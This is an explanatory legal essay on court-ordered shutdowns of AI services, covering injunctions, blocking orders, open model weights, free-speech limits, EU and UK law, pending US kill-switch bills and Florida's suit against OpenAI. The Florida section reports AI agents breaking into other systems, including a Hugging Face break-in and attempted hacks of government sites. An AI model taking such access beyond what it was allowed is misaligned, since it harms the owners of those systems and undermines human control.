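# Court-ordered shutdown of AI services and open model weights

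## What is a court-ordered shutdown?

A court-ordered shutdown is a judge's order that takes an online service out of use by requiring either its operators to stop running it or other companies to stop carrying it. Courts have issued such orders against file-sharing services, websites and messaging apps, and claimants now ask for them against AI systems. A court-ordered shutdown differs from an internet shutdown, in which a government cuts a whole region off the network. The term covers several legal remedies that work in different ways, from a two-week emergency ban to the seizure of a web address.

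### The kinds of order

Most shutdowns start with an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, backed by penalties for disobedience. A claimant can get one at several stages of a lawsuit, and US federal practice is a convenient example.

The emergency version is the temporary restraining order. Under Rule 65 in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (2010), a judge may issue one without warning the other side. The applicant must swear to specific facts showing that irreparable harm would occur before the other side could be heard, and the applicant's lawyer must explain in writing why the judge should not wait. An order issued without notice expires after 14 days at most, unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side agrees to a longer term. The other side can also ask the judge to lift it after giving the applicant two days'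 notice.

A preliminary injunction (some courts say "temporary injunction") lasts until the court decides the case, which can take years. The defendant must have notice of the request. The applicant normally has to provide security to cover the defendant's losses if the injunction turns out to have been wrong. The amount could be very large for a service with millions of paying users, but a US government agency doesn't have to provide any. A permanent injunction comes at the end of the case, if the court finds against the defendant, and often has no expiry date.

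A seizure warrant authorises officers to take property, such as a server or a bank account, whether or not the owner cooperates, while an injunction orders a person to act in a certain way and depends on that person's obedience. The owner often learns of a seizure only afterwards. The most important kind online is domain seizure, in which the authorities take control of a website's name so that it no longer leads to the site. Private claimants have a narrower option in US copyright cases, where a judge may impound infringing goods without warning if the claimant makes a strong case that a warning would let the infringer defeat the order.

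A blocking order requires internet providers to stop their customers from reaching a site or app. The service keeps running and keeps its property, but people in one country have trouble reaching it. Claimants tend to seek this kind of order when the operator is abroad, is anonymous or ignores the court.

### How courts enforce their orders

In the United States, a defendant who disobeys an injunction can be held in contempt of court. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Tests for Distinguishing Between Civil and Criminal Contempt* distinguishes the two kinds by their purpose. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience. The judge may set a fixed jail term or a flat fine, and obeying late is not a complete defence. Civil contempt compensates the injured party or pushes the defendant to comply. A sanction meant to force compliance ends when the defendant obeys, so a person jailed for civil contempt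 holds the "keys to his own cell". Because the defendant can end the sanction by obeying, the safeguards are lighter. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, has explained that a judge can impose coercive civil sanctions after notice and a hearing, without a jury or proof beyond reasonable doubt.

A company cannot go to jail, so courts usually pressure it with mounting fines, but these do not always work. In one appeal before Judge Stahl, the defendants had violated a preliminary injunction and continued to do so despite escalating unpaid fines and a civil arrest warrant.

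Several European legal systems use penalty payments, which the court sets in advance. French law prohibits physically forcing a person to act or to refrain from acting, so the court attaches a sum of money to the obligation, and the sum grows with the length of the delay or the number of breaches (European Judicial Network, *How to enforce a court decision*). In March 2026, an Amsterdam court banned X and X.AI from letting the chatbot Grok make sexual deepfakes of Dutch residents, with a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million (Golunova, 2026, *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*). The penalty would reach that cap after a hundred days, which would ruin a small firm, but a very rich one could pay it and keep violating the order, at least until the claimant went back to court for a higher penalty.

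Seizure doesn't require pressure to comply, because the authorities already hold the seized property. Blocking orders rarely require much pressure either, because internet providers are established local companies with little reason to defy a court for the sake of someone else's website.

### One function or the whole service, a court or a regulator

The Amsterdam ban targeted one thing Grok did, whereas a whole-service order stops a service altogether. The difference is greater for AI than for a music-sharing site because a single model uses the same machinery for thousands of unrelated tasks. A company can delete an "edit this photo" button in an afternoon, but it cannot remove a subject from a model as easily. It has to train the model to refuse, or filter requests and answers, and some will get through. An order against one function therefore leads to continuing disputes about how many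 failures amount to a breach. Anyone can check whether a whole-service order has worked, but such an order takes away every lawful use. Judges can also combine the two by forbidding a company to offer a product until it has dealt with the offending function.

In many countries, data-protection authorities, communications regulators and ministries can also act against a service without a court order. A company that objects can go to court afterwards, but may have to comply in the meantime. These challenges can fail. In October 2026 Meta, TikTok and X lost one in the British High Court over demands for data from Ofcom, the communications regulator (The Straits Times, *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety*, 2026). For AI, the European Commission's *Power to request measures* lists what the Commission, acting as regulator, may request from the provider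 of a general-purpose model, including restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.

Sometimes a regulator must persuade a judge first. Under Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom can apply to a court for an order against the businesses that support a service. The judge must weigh the rights of the provider, the businesses that would have to act and users in the United Kingdom. This requirement affects who bears the loss during the dispute, because when a regulator acts alone, the service may be offline for weeks before any judge looks at the reasons.

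### The AI side in plain words

An AI model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are learned in training. Anyone who has this file, ordinary software and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

A hosted model runs on its developer's or a partner's servers. Users send it requests and get answers back, but never hold the weights. Other companies' software reaches it through an API, an interface that accepts requests from programs. Many products that look like independent chatbots add little to another company's API. A reseller is a business that sells access to models it did not make, with or without the developer's permission.

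Open weights are model weights published for anyone to download. People often call these models "open source", though Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most such releases leave out the training data and the training process. Websites called model hubs, such as Hugging Face and ModelScope, store and distribute the files. Anyone who has downloaded a model can train it further, compress it or merge it with another, then upload the result, known as a derivative model. Further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training. Derivatives uploaded to the hubs do not reliably keep the original developer's restrictions on use.

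The developer of a hosted model can watch how people use it, close an abuser's account and change the model for everyone at once. The developer gives up this control by publishing the weights. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close an open one. A model that a court could easily shut down one month can therefore be very hard to shut down the next. Z.AI, the Chinese developer that wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, first to vetted security partners, then more widely and through the API, and finally as open weights. Until that last step, a court could have dealt with GLM-5.3 as a hosted model.

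### Where a service can be cut

Suppose a small company runs a chatbot called Marlow. The company trained the model itself and hosts it on machines rented from a cloud provider. People reach Marlow through a website, a phone app and an API. Most use it for free, and some pay a monthly fee.

A court will normally start with the operator. If the company obeys an order to shut down the whole service, visitors to the website see a notice instead of the chat box, users can open the app but not log in, and businesses using the API receive error messages. All of this can happen within minutes. If the order covers a single country, the company blocks users there by location, and the service continues as usual elsewhere. If the order covers one function, Marlow stays online but declines that kind of request.

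If the company ignores the court, or nobody can find it, attention shifts to its intermediaries, the companies that carry, host, list or collect money for a service without running it. The cloud host has the most power because it can switch off the machines. To a user, this looks like a breakdown in which the page doesn't load or the chatbot never replies. Marlow stays down until its owner moves it to another host. That could take days if the company kept a copy of the weights and its customer records elsewhere, and much longer if it did not. A large model also needs many specialised chips, so fewer hosts can run it than can run an ordinary website.

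Targeting the domain name is less effective. The organisation that keeps the register of names can redirect Marlow's address, so that visitors see a government seizure notice or a browser error. The app probably fails too, since it looks up the same name. But the machines are still running, and the company can bring Marlow back under a new name as soon as it can tell its users what the name is.

Internet providers can block Marlow by its name or by its server's numerical address. When a provider blocks the name, its directory returns a false answer to anyone who looks up the site. The Internet Society (2020), a non-profit that promotes an open internet, explains that the user then sees either a page announcing the block or a message that no such site exists. When a provider blocks the address, it refuses to connect to the server and the page hangs. Many unrelated sites can share one address.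 The Internet Society's *Perspectives on Internet Content Blocking* (2025) gives the example of a pirate streaming site and a small shop on the same server, where blocking the first also takes down the second. The loss of lawful sites that an order did not target is known as over-blocking. The block does not affect customers of providers outside the order, and other customers can often get around it by switching to another directory service or by using a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through a computer somewhere else.

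App stores can only partly block access to Marlow. If they remove the app, new users cannot find it, but people who already have it can usually keep using it without updates, and the website still works.

Cutting off payments works even more slowly. Subscribers can no longer pay, but free users see no difference. Every answer costs the company money in computing, though, so a chatbot with no income may not last long. Under the Online Safety Act, a British court can order payment services, search engines, social media companies and advertising networks to withdraw from a service, even if that means ending existing contracts. If that would not be enough to prevent significant harm, the court can order internet providers and app stores to restrict access.

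A reseller might sell a homework helper built on Marlow's API. If the operator or the cloud host stops Marlow, the helper fails at the same moment, and its customers may never learn why. If home internet providers block Marlow's website, the helper probably keeps working, because the requests come from the reseller's servers.

If the company had published Marlow's weights a month before the court acted, copies already downloaded to people's own machines would keep working whichever of these points the court chose, even if the hub deleted its files.

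### Three questions to ask of any order

US rules require an injunction to describe the acts it bans in reasonable detail, in the order itself. An order to "stop operating Marlow" meets that requirement far more easily than an order to "stop Marlow from giving dangerous advice".

A US injunction binds the parties, their officers, employees, agents and lawyers, and others who actively work with them, provided they have actual notice of it. It ordinarily does not bind an unrelated person who has already downloaded the weights.

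Marlow's maker controls the servers, accounts and API keys as long as it alone has the weights. After it publishes the weights, it still controls its own servers, and a court can order it to switch those off.

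## When will a court close a whole service, and whom can it bind?

US courts rarely close a whole service when a narrower order would protect the claimant. A private claimant must pass a demanding four-part test to get an injunction, while governments can get one more easily. The First Amendment also limits any court's power to ban speech in advance. European courts can go further in one respect, by ordering internet providers to block a website even when the providers are not accused of wrongdoing.

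### The four-part tests

The U.S. Supreme Court set out the test for a preliminary injunction in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008). The claimant must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that an injunction is in the public interest. Irreparable harm means harm that money cannot make good later, such as a death.

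In *Winter*, environmental groups sued to stop the US Navy from using a type of sonar in exercises off southern California, to protect whales and other marine mammals. The Navy answered that it had trained with this sonar there for 40 years without a documented injury to a marine mammal. The trial judge banned the sonar from the exercises, but the appeals court found the ban too broad, and the judge then allowed the sonar under restrictions. The U.S. Supreme Court lifted the two restrictions that the Navy contested. It held that a mere possibility of irreparable harm was not enough to justify them and that, even apart from that, the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the harm to the groups. An AI developer facing a shutdown request would argue along the same lines, and could point to the hospitals and businesses that rely on its model.

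A claimant who wants a permanent injunction after a full trial faces a similar test. After MercExchange won a patent case against the auction site eBay, the appeals court that hears patent cases held that an injunction should follow almost automatically. Justice Clarence Thomas (2006), writing for a unanimous Supreme Court in *eBay Inc. v. Mercexchange, L.L.C*, rejected that rule. The winner must still show that it has suffered irreparable injury, that damages would not make up for it, that the balance of hardships justifies an injunction, and that an injunction would not harm the public interest. The trial judge later refused MercExchange its injunction. Four justices added that damages may well be enough when the invention is a small component of a product and the patent owner is using the threat of an injunction as leverage. An author whose books make up a tiny part of a model's training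 data could face the same objection.

The Supreme Court held in *Califano v. Yamasaki* (1979) that an injunction should burden the defendant no more than is necessary to give the claimant complete relief. If Marlow, the imaginary chatbot, gave its users instructions for making explosives, a judge would probably order the company to stop those answers before considering anything wider. The case for closing Marlow would be much stronger if the company ignored that order or could not make its filters work. It would also be stronger if hardly anyone used Marlow for anything legal, because a shutdown would then do the public very little harm.

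### Why governments have an easier path

Many statutes make it easier for officials to get an injunction. Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, for instance, the judge weighs the equities and the agency's likelihood of success, and the agency doesn't have to prove irreparable harm. The California Supreme Court set out a similar rule in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983). If a government sues under a law that provides for injunctions and shows that it will probably win, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. If the defendant shows that the injunction would do it grave or irreparable harm, the presumption is rebutted and the judge compares the actual harms. A company facing the loss of its whole service could usually show such harm, so the presumption helps a government more when it asks for a narrow order.

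Whether a court will close a whole service depends largely on how the legislature worded the statute. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the National Labor Relations Board had to meet the ordinary four-part test for a preliminary injunction, because Congress had not clearly replaced it.

States mainly use consumer-protection law against chatbots. Florida's attorney general accuses OpenAI of deceptive and harmful practices and asked a court in September 2026 for a temporary injunction against the company. California has its own suit. Scribner (2026), in *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT*, writes that if Florida wins, OpenAI could have to change ChatGPT in Florida or stop offering some services there. He calls a complete statewide shutdown an extreme scenario and notes that federal law could override some state rules.

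A government can also sue for public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as the use of a road. The usual remedy is an order to end the nuisance, which for a building can mean closing it. Courts disagree about whether the doctrine, which developed around land, covers products. An Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million over its opioid painkillers, but the state's supreme court reversed the judgment in 2021, partly because a manufacturer does not generally control its product after selling it. That reasoning would help a developer who has published a model's weights, but would do little for one who runs the model on its own servers and can change it at any time.

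### Who has to obey

Because Rule 65 requires specific terms, appeals courts regularly throw out injunctions that merely tell a defendant to obey the law. Injunctions sought in AI safety cases could face the same problem. Florida has asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails that a third party has approved. A court could easily check whether OpenAI had the approval, but the third party would decide what OpenAI had to do, so the company could challenge the order as too vague.

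An injunction binds the defendant and any outsiders in "active concert or participation" with the defendant. In *Arista Records, LLC v. Tkach* (2015), Judge Alison Nathan applied those words to an internet company that had no part in the original wrong. The case concerned a copycat of Grooveshark, a music-streaming site that had agreed to a permanent injunction in spring 2015 after losing copyright suits. The copycat appeared shortly afterwards, and the record companies obtained a temporary restraining order against its mostly anonymous operators.

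The order was hard to enforce because the operators kept moving the site to new addresses. They had registered .io and .pw addresses through Namecheap, a Californian company, which disabled both when it received the order. They registered a .vc address through a different company, Dynadot, and lost that too, so they registered a .li address through a company in Switzerland. The record companies then turned to CloudFlare, whose servers translated the site's name into the numerical address of the machine behind it, made its pages load faster and protected them from attacks.

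CloudFlare argued that its systems worked passively and automatically, and that it gave the site the same service it gave everyone else. Nathan held that its motives did not matter. CloudFlare knew of the order by 14 May, and the next day an anonymous user set up the .li address on a free CloudFlare account. The company also argued that obeying would be futile, because the operators could find another provider or do the job themselves. Nathan answered that the record companies did not have to show that the site would disappear without CloudFlare, and that it was enough that CloudFlare was knowingly helping people reach it.

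Nathan accepted the long-standing principle that a court cannot enjoin "the world at large", and she did not decide whether an injunction could bind companies with a more remote connection to a banned site. She distinguished *Blockowicz v. Williams*, in which an appeals court had declined to enforce an injunction against a website that left defamatory posts online. That website had dealt with the people who wrote the posts long before the injunction, while CloudFlare took on the new address afterwards. CloudFlare asked her to modify the injunction (CloudFlare, 2015), and she narrowed its duty that summer. The company had to act against infringing Grooveshark sites it knew about, but did not have to search its customers for the name.

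A cloud company that kept renting chips to Marlow after receiving a shutdown order would be in a weaker position than CloudFlare, because its machines would be running the banned service itself. The case of a model hub is less clear. If a developer uploaded weights before the injunction and the hub merely left them up, the hub could rely on *Blockowicz*. If the hub accepted a new upload from the same developer after receiving the order, its position would be much closer to CloudFlare's.

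In a case about another music site, MP3Skull, CloudFlare later argued that copyright law's own rules on injunctions against online service providers should apply to it instead of Rule 65. According to a University of Akron blog commentary that strongly favours the copyright owners, Judge Cooke disagreed and held that the copyright rules do not weaken a court's power over outsiders who may be in active concert with a defendant.

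People who obtained their copies before the order have a better defence. LexPlug's *Paramount Pictures Corp. v. Carol Publishing Group, Inc* summarises a 1998 case about *The Joy of Trek*, a book on the *Star Trek* series. The publisher had shipped nearly 6,000 copies to distributors and shops before the injunction. The buyers could return unsold copies, but they owned the books on delivery, and the judge held that the injunction did not bind them when they resold the books independently. Someone who downloaded open weights before an injunction appears to be in a similar position. The comparison is imperfect because developers usually license their weights, and a licence can give them some continuing rights over the copies.

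Judges have sometimes bound people who had no part in a case. In *United States v. Hall*, a dispute over school desegregation in Florida, a judge barred outsiders who knew of his order from a high school's grounds. Hall went in anyway and later argued that he was not a party and had acted independently. In 1972 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld his conviction for contempt, reasoning that he had threatened the judge's ability to settle the case between the parties.

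In 2019, the same court took a stricter view of whom an injunction can bind. A Texas federal judge had blocked a national rule on overtime pay, and a worker in New Jersey sued the restaurant chain Chipotle under that rule. Chipotle sought to have her and her lawyers held in contempt, arguing that the US Department of Labor had already represented her interests in Texas. The trial court found them in contempt, but the Fifth Circuit reversed. A person running a downloaded model at home is more like the Chipotle worker than like Hall, who entered the building that the judge was trying to protect.

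Someone who is not a party to a case but knowingly helps a defendant break a federal injunction can face contempt proceedings wherever they are in the United States. Julia Schwartz found that every court to consider the point allowed these proceedings, even if the person had no other ties to the court's area, according to Conflict of Laws' *Schwartz on Aiding and Abetting Jurisdiction in the US*. Her article addresses the harder case of people abroad, which matters for AI because some large model hubs, such as ModelScope, are Chinese.

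### Can one state's court halt work done in another?

A state court can hear any kind of claim against a company that is incorporated or headquartered in that state. In other states, the claim must arise from or relate to what the company does there. A court with power over the company can in principle order it to act, or to stop acting, beyond the state's borders.

The harder question is whether the state's law justifies such an order. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court held that Alabama could not punish a carmaker to change its lawful conduct in other states. But a state can set conditions for sales inside its borders even when the effects fall mostly outside them. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers had lived in cramped pens, although nearly all the farms were in other states.

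On these rulings, a Florida court could fairly safely forbid OpenAI to offer a model in Florida until the company added safeguards. An order to stop developing models in California would be much easier to challenge, and Florida has asked for something close to that. OpenAI could also argue that an order limited to Florida would be enough to protect users there. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges may not grant relief beyond what the claimants before them need. The ruling doesn't govern state courts, but it would give a federal judge hearing a single state's case a reason to limit the order to that state.

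A shutdown order can also be hard to enforce outside the state where it was issued. The Supreme Court said in *Baker v. General Motors* (1998) that a state's methods of enforcing its judgments do not carry over to other states. A Florida judge could impose fines for contempt and collect them from what the company owns or earns in Florida, but could not count on a California court to jail anyone or switch off a data centre. A California court wouldn't have this problem with OpenAI, which has its headquarters in San Francisco.

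### Free speech and the closure of a whole outlet

The First Amendment makes it especially hard for a US court to impose a prior restraint, which is a ban on speech before it is published. The main precedent, *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), involved a court-ordered shutdown. A Minnesota law treated a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance, and a judge used it to close *The Saturday Press*, which had accused Minneapolis officials of tolerating gangsters. The Supreme Court overturned the closure by five votes to four. The officials could sue the paper for damages over what it had printed, but the state could not block future issues because of past ones. The Court left room for exceptions, such as banning reports of troop movements in wartime.

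*Vance v. Universal Amusement* (1980) applied similar reasoning to cinemas. Texas used its nuisance law to stop cinemas that had shown obscene films from showing such films in future, before any court had reviewed the new films. The Supreme Court struck down the procedure. An owner who defied a temporary ban could be punished for contempt even if the film later turned out to be lawful, so cautious owners would avoid legal films as well.

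The leading case in favor of closure is *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986). A sheriff's deputy had seen prostitution and public sex in an adult bookshop in New York State, and a public-health law allowed a court to close the building for a year. The Supreme Court found no First Amendment problem, because the law targeted illegal conduct that had nothing to do with selling books, and the owner could sell the same books elsewhere. New York's highest court then protected the shop under the state constitution, holding that the authorities first had to show that measures against the offending individuals would not be enough.

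The arguments over an AI shutdown therefore depend on the reason for it. If a state asks a court to close a chatbot because of what it tells people, the company will cite *Near* and *Vance*. If the state acts because a developer's agents broke into other companies' computers, it can argue that it is dealing with illegal conduct, as in *Arcara*. The developer would have a weaker alternative than the bookseller had, because customers of a closed model can't get the same model from anyone else.

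Users have their own interest in keeping access to a service. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred registered sex offenders from social networks open to children. The state could have banned specific acts, such as contacting a minor, without cutting people off from what the Court called "the modern public square". Such arguments can fail, as in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), where the Court upheld the federal law against TikTok.

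### Are a model's answers or its weights speech?

These cases protect an AI company only if a court accepts that its product involves speech. For published software, that debate dates to the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption programs as munitions and publishing one online could require an export licence. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student, wanted to publish one he had written. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled that source code, the human-readable form of a program, was speech and that the licensing rules were a prior restraint. The full court withdrew the ruling to reconsider the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so *Bernstein* never became a binding precedent.

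In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that courts should also consider what code does when they decide how much regulation to allow. In practice this means intermediate scrutiny, under which the government must show an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and must not restrict much more speech than it needs to. In the litigation over DeCSS, a program for unlocking DVDs, another appeals court also treated code as speech but still upheld an order against posting it.

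The reasoning in *Junger* applies less clearly to weights than to source code. Programmers write source code and can read it, but nobody writes a model's billions of numbers or can read them as text, so the government could compare weights to a machine part. The best reply is that researchers publish weights so that others can study and modify them, and that a growing field tries to work out what the numbers represent. I doubt a court would give weights more protection than source code, which gets only intermediate scrutiny. A ban on publishing any weights at all would probably fail that standard, but a ban on publishing one model's weights would have a reasonable chance of surviving if solid evidence showed that the model could help people carry out serious attacks.

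A chatbot's answers raise a different problem, because no person chooses the words. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that a platform's choices about which posts to show can be its own expression. A developer makes comparable choices when it trains a model to refuse certain subjects. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in a separate opinion, questioned whether First Amendment protection would extend to decisions a company leaves to an AI tool. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech, but let the company rely on its users' right to receive information.

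The users' right to receive information is the stronger argument against a shutdown, since it doesn't depend on whether a machine can express anything. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people notify the post office before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the Americans who wanted to read it. A court that accepted this argument for a chatbot could still order changes to the chatbot, but the government would have to explain why it needed to close the whole service.

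### Europe and the United Kingdom

Article 8(3) of the EU's 2001 copyright directive requires member states to let copyright owners seek injunctions against intermediaries whose services other people use to infringe. The owner doesn't have to show that the intermediary was at fault or, as Rule 65 would require, that it was working with the infringer.

In *UPC Telekabel* (2014), the Court of Justice of the EU held that a national court can order an internet provider to block a site even if the provider has no dealings with it. Two film companies wanted an Austrian provider to block kino.to, a site that offered films without permission. The Court held that the order could bind the provider because its customers could use its network to reach the films. The national court could also leave the method to the provider, which would avoid penalties by showing that it had taken all reasonable measures.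 Those measures must at least seriously discourage people from visiting the site, without needlessly cutting them off from lawful information. Users must also be able to challenge the block in court.

Article 8(3) covers only copyright and related rights, so it would not apply to a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice. English courts can also rely on their general power to grant injunctions. In *Cartier v. Sky*, the High Court held in 2014 that this power allowed it to order internet providers to block websites that infringed trade marks by selling counterfeit luxury goods. The UK Supreme Court later ruled that the trade mark owners had to pay the providers' costs of carrying out the block.

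The European Court of Human Rights, which hears cases from the 46 countries of the Council of Europe, limits how much lawful material a block may take down. In *Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), a Turkish court ordered a block on one website that it considered insulting to the country's founder. The telecoms authority said it could do this only by blocking all of Google Sites, which hosted the page. A doctoral student lost access to his own academic site as a result. In *Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020), the authorities blocked the IP address of a site of cannabis-themed folk tales, which also took down a publishing-news site on the same server. The student and the owner of the news site both won their cases. Blocking a cloud address that an AI service shares with other sites would raise the same objection, that the block also takes down unrelated lawful material.

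In *OOO Flavus v. Russia*, decided the same day as *Kharitonov*, the Court also ruled against Russia for blocking entire opposition news sites. It called blocking a whole website an extreme measure and compared it to banning a newspaper or television station. A European government seeking to close a general-purpose chatbot over a few of its answers would have to address that comparison.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and other intermediary services, makes a temporary shutdown a last resort. Under Article 51(3), the national regulator must have used up its other powers, and the breach must be continuing and causing serious harm. The regulator first requires the company's management to adopt a plan for ending the breach. If that fails and the breach involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety, the regulator can ask a judge to restrict access to the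 service, after giving interested parties at least two weeks to comment. The restriction normally lasts four weeks, and the judge can allow extensions. The Act wasn't written with standalone chatbots in mind, and it may not cover those that neither host users' posts nor work as search engines.

Under Britain's Online Safety Act, a court can issue interim restriction orders against payment firms, internet providers and others if the likely harm is too serious to wait for a full decision. The regulator, Ofcom, said in 2024 that the Act covers chatbots that search the web or let users share content with one another, which leaves some chatbots out. Through the end of 2025, Ofcom relied on fines and did not obtain a restriction order. It fined the message board 4chan £20,000, which 4chan refused to pay. Parliament created the orders for targets such as foreign operators with no British staff or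 assets.

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model without going to a judge first. Before making that request, it can hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. A developer that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the fine in the EU's courts. Article 93 doesn't let the Commission order internet providers to block a model, so a developer with no business in Europe might ignore the request.

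### What the pending US bills would add

Three proposals before the US Congress would let a government department stop an AI model without first meeting the tests that courts apply. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them on 4 December 2026, when none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so suits like Florida's could continue.

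Hashim and his co-authors consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest proposal. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before deployment, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The sponsors have published a discussion draft but not yet formally introduced the bill. It would also include an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to Rep. Sara Jacobs's office in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). That power would take effect almost immediately, while most other measures would wait 18 months.

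Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model (Targeted News Service, 3 December). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. Its July version would require each of the largest developers to hire an independent verifier, according to a summary from the office of Rep. Trahan (2026). The emergency order process would start when a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, which it would have 72 hours to refer to the Commerce Secretary. Trahan has since revised the bill.

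A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Lieu and Rep. Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. Developers could comply only for hosted models.

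This Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Requiring approval before release would also revive the dispute in *Bernstein*. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state film censor seeking to ban a film must go to court quickly and prove that the ban is justified. If judges decide that releasing a model is speech, AI developers will ask for the same protection, which would require a regulator that blocked a release to defend its decision in court soon afterward.

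## What orders have been sought or made against AI services?

Courts have so far made only narrow orders against the large AI companies. Judges have banned one chatbot feature, ordered one user's account locked and stopped a company using a brand name, while leaving the services running. Florida has asked for much more, including a ban on new OpenAI models that lack outside safeguards. Requests to close a service entirely have mainly concerned "nudify" sites, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The operators of these sites are often hard to identify.

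### Florida's suit over ChatGPT

Florida sued five OpenAI entities and their chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 in the circuit court for Highlands County. In its *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office accused them of advertising ChatGPT as safe for teenagers although it had encouraged suicide, helped mass shooters and made young users dependent on it. It also alleged that OpenAI collects data from children under 13 without parental consent, and that tens of thousands of them use ChatGPT in Florida. The ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance.

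The state asked for damages, civil penalties of up to $10,000 per wilful violation, and permanent injunctions. One injunction would bar OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 until it had notified their parents and obtained verifiable consent. Another would bar it from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them. OpenAI could comply with both without taking ChatGPT offline.

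Florida's nuisance claim could lead to a broader order. The state wants the court to declare that the "marketing, promotion, sale, and distribution" of ChatGPT in Florida is a public nuisance, and to ban the practices that break the nuisance statutes. If distributing ChatGPT is itself the nuisance, the obvious remedy is to stop distributing it there. But Florida also claims a design defect, arguing that OpenAI could have left out the harmful features and still had a working chatbot. A judge who agreed would have little reason to order more than a redesign.

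OpenAI denied enabling violence and pointed to its safety measures, according to The Daily Record's *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI over child safety risks* (2026). The case then spent part of the summer in federal court. Florida's claim about children's data relies on standards in a federal privacy law, although the state says it is suing only under its own law. In September a federal judge in Fort Pierce sent the case back to state court. The judge found that the federal court had no jurisdiction over state consumer claims based on a breach of federal law, and that federal law had not completely displaced the state's claims, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). The return to state court helps Florida because the Supreme Court's 2025 limit on broad injunctions binds only federal judges.

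On 28 September the state asked for a temporary injunction, and by then it wanted a good deal more than it had in June. According to Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, Florida asked the court to order OpenAI to:

- stop developing new AI models without independent safety guardrails;
- keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT;
- stop collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards;
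- stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy;
- stop ChatGPT from imitating a person, including by using first-person language, and from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

The request covers Altman as well as OpenAI, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. That would give the court more leverage, since it could jail Altman for contempt.

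To support the ban on new models, Florida relied on incidents in which OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks with little human direction) got into other people's systems. The best known is the July break-in at Hugging Face, the model hub. Stan lists others, including an attack on the coding service RubyGems, attempted hacks of US government websites and access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal. Florida also argued that OpenAI's leaders had publicly endorsed limits on their own work and had "asked the government to tie them to the mast".

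The mast argument has some force when the judge weighs hardships, because a company that has called for a slower pace can't easily claim that slowing down would ruin it. It does much less to show that Florida is likely to win, because a company can support regulation in general without consenting to a particular order from a county court, and the state must still prove a breach of Florida law.

OpenAI has a good objection to the ban on new models. Florida filed its June complaint before the Hugging Face break-in, and the complaint is about what ChatGPT tells its users and how OpenAI advertises it. A temporary injunction is supposed to concern the same claims as the suit. In *De Beers Consolidated Mines v. United States* (1945), the US Supreme Court threw out a preliminary injunction because it dealt with a matter entirely outside the issues in the case. A Florida judge might well follow that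 reasoning, although the state could respond by amending its complaint.

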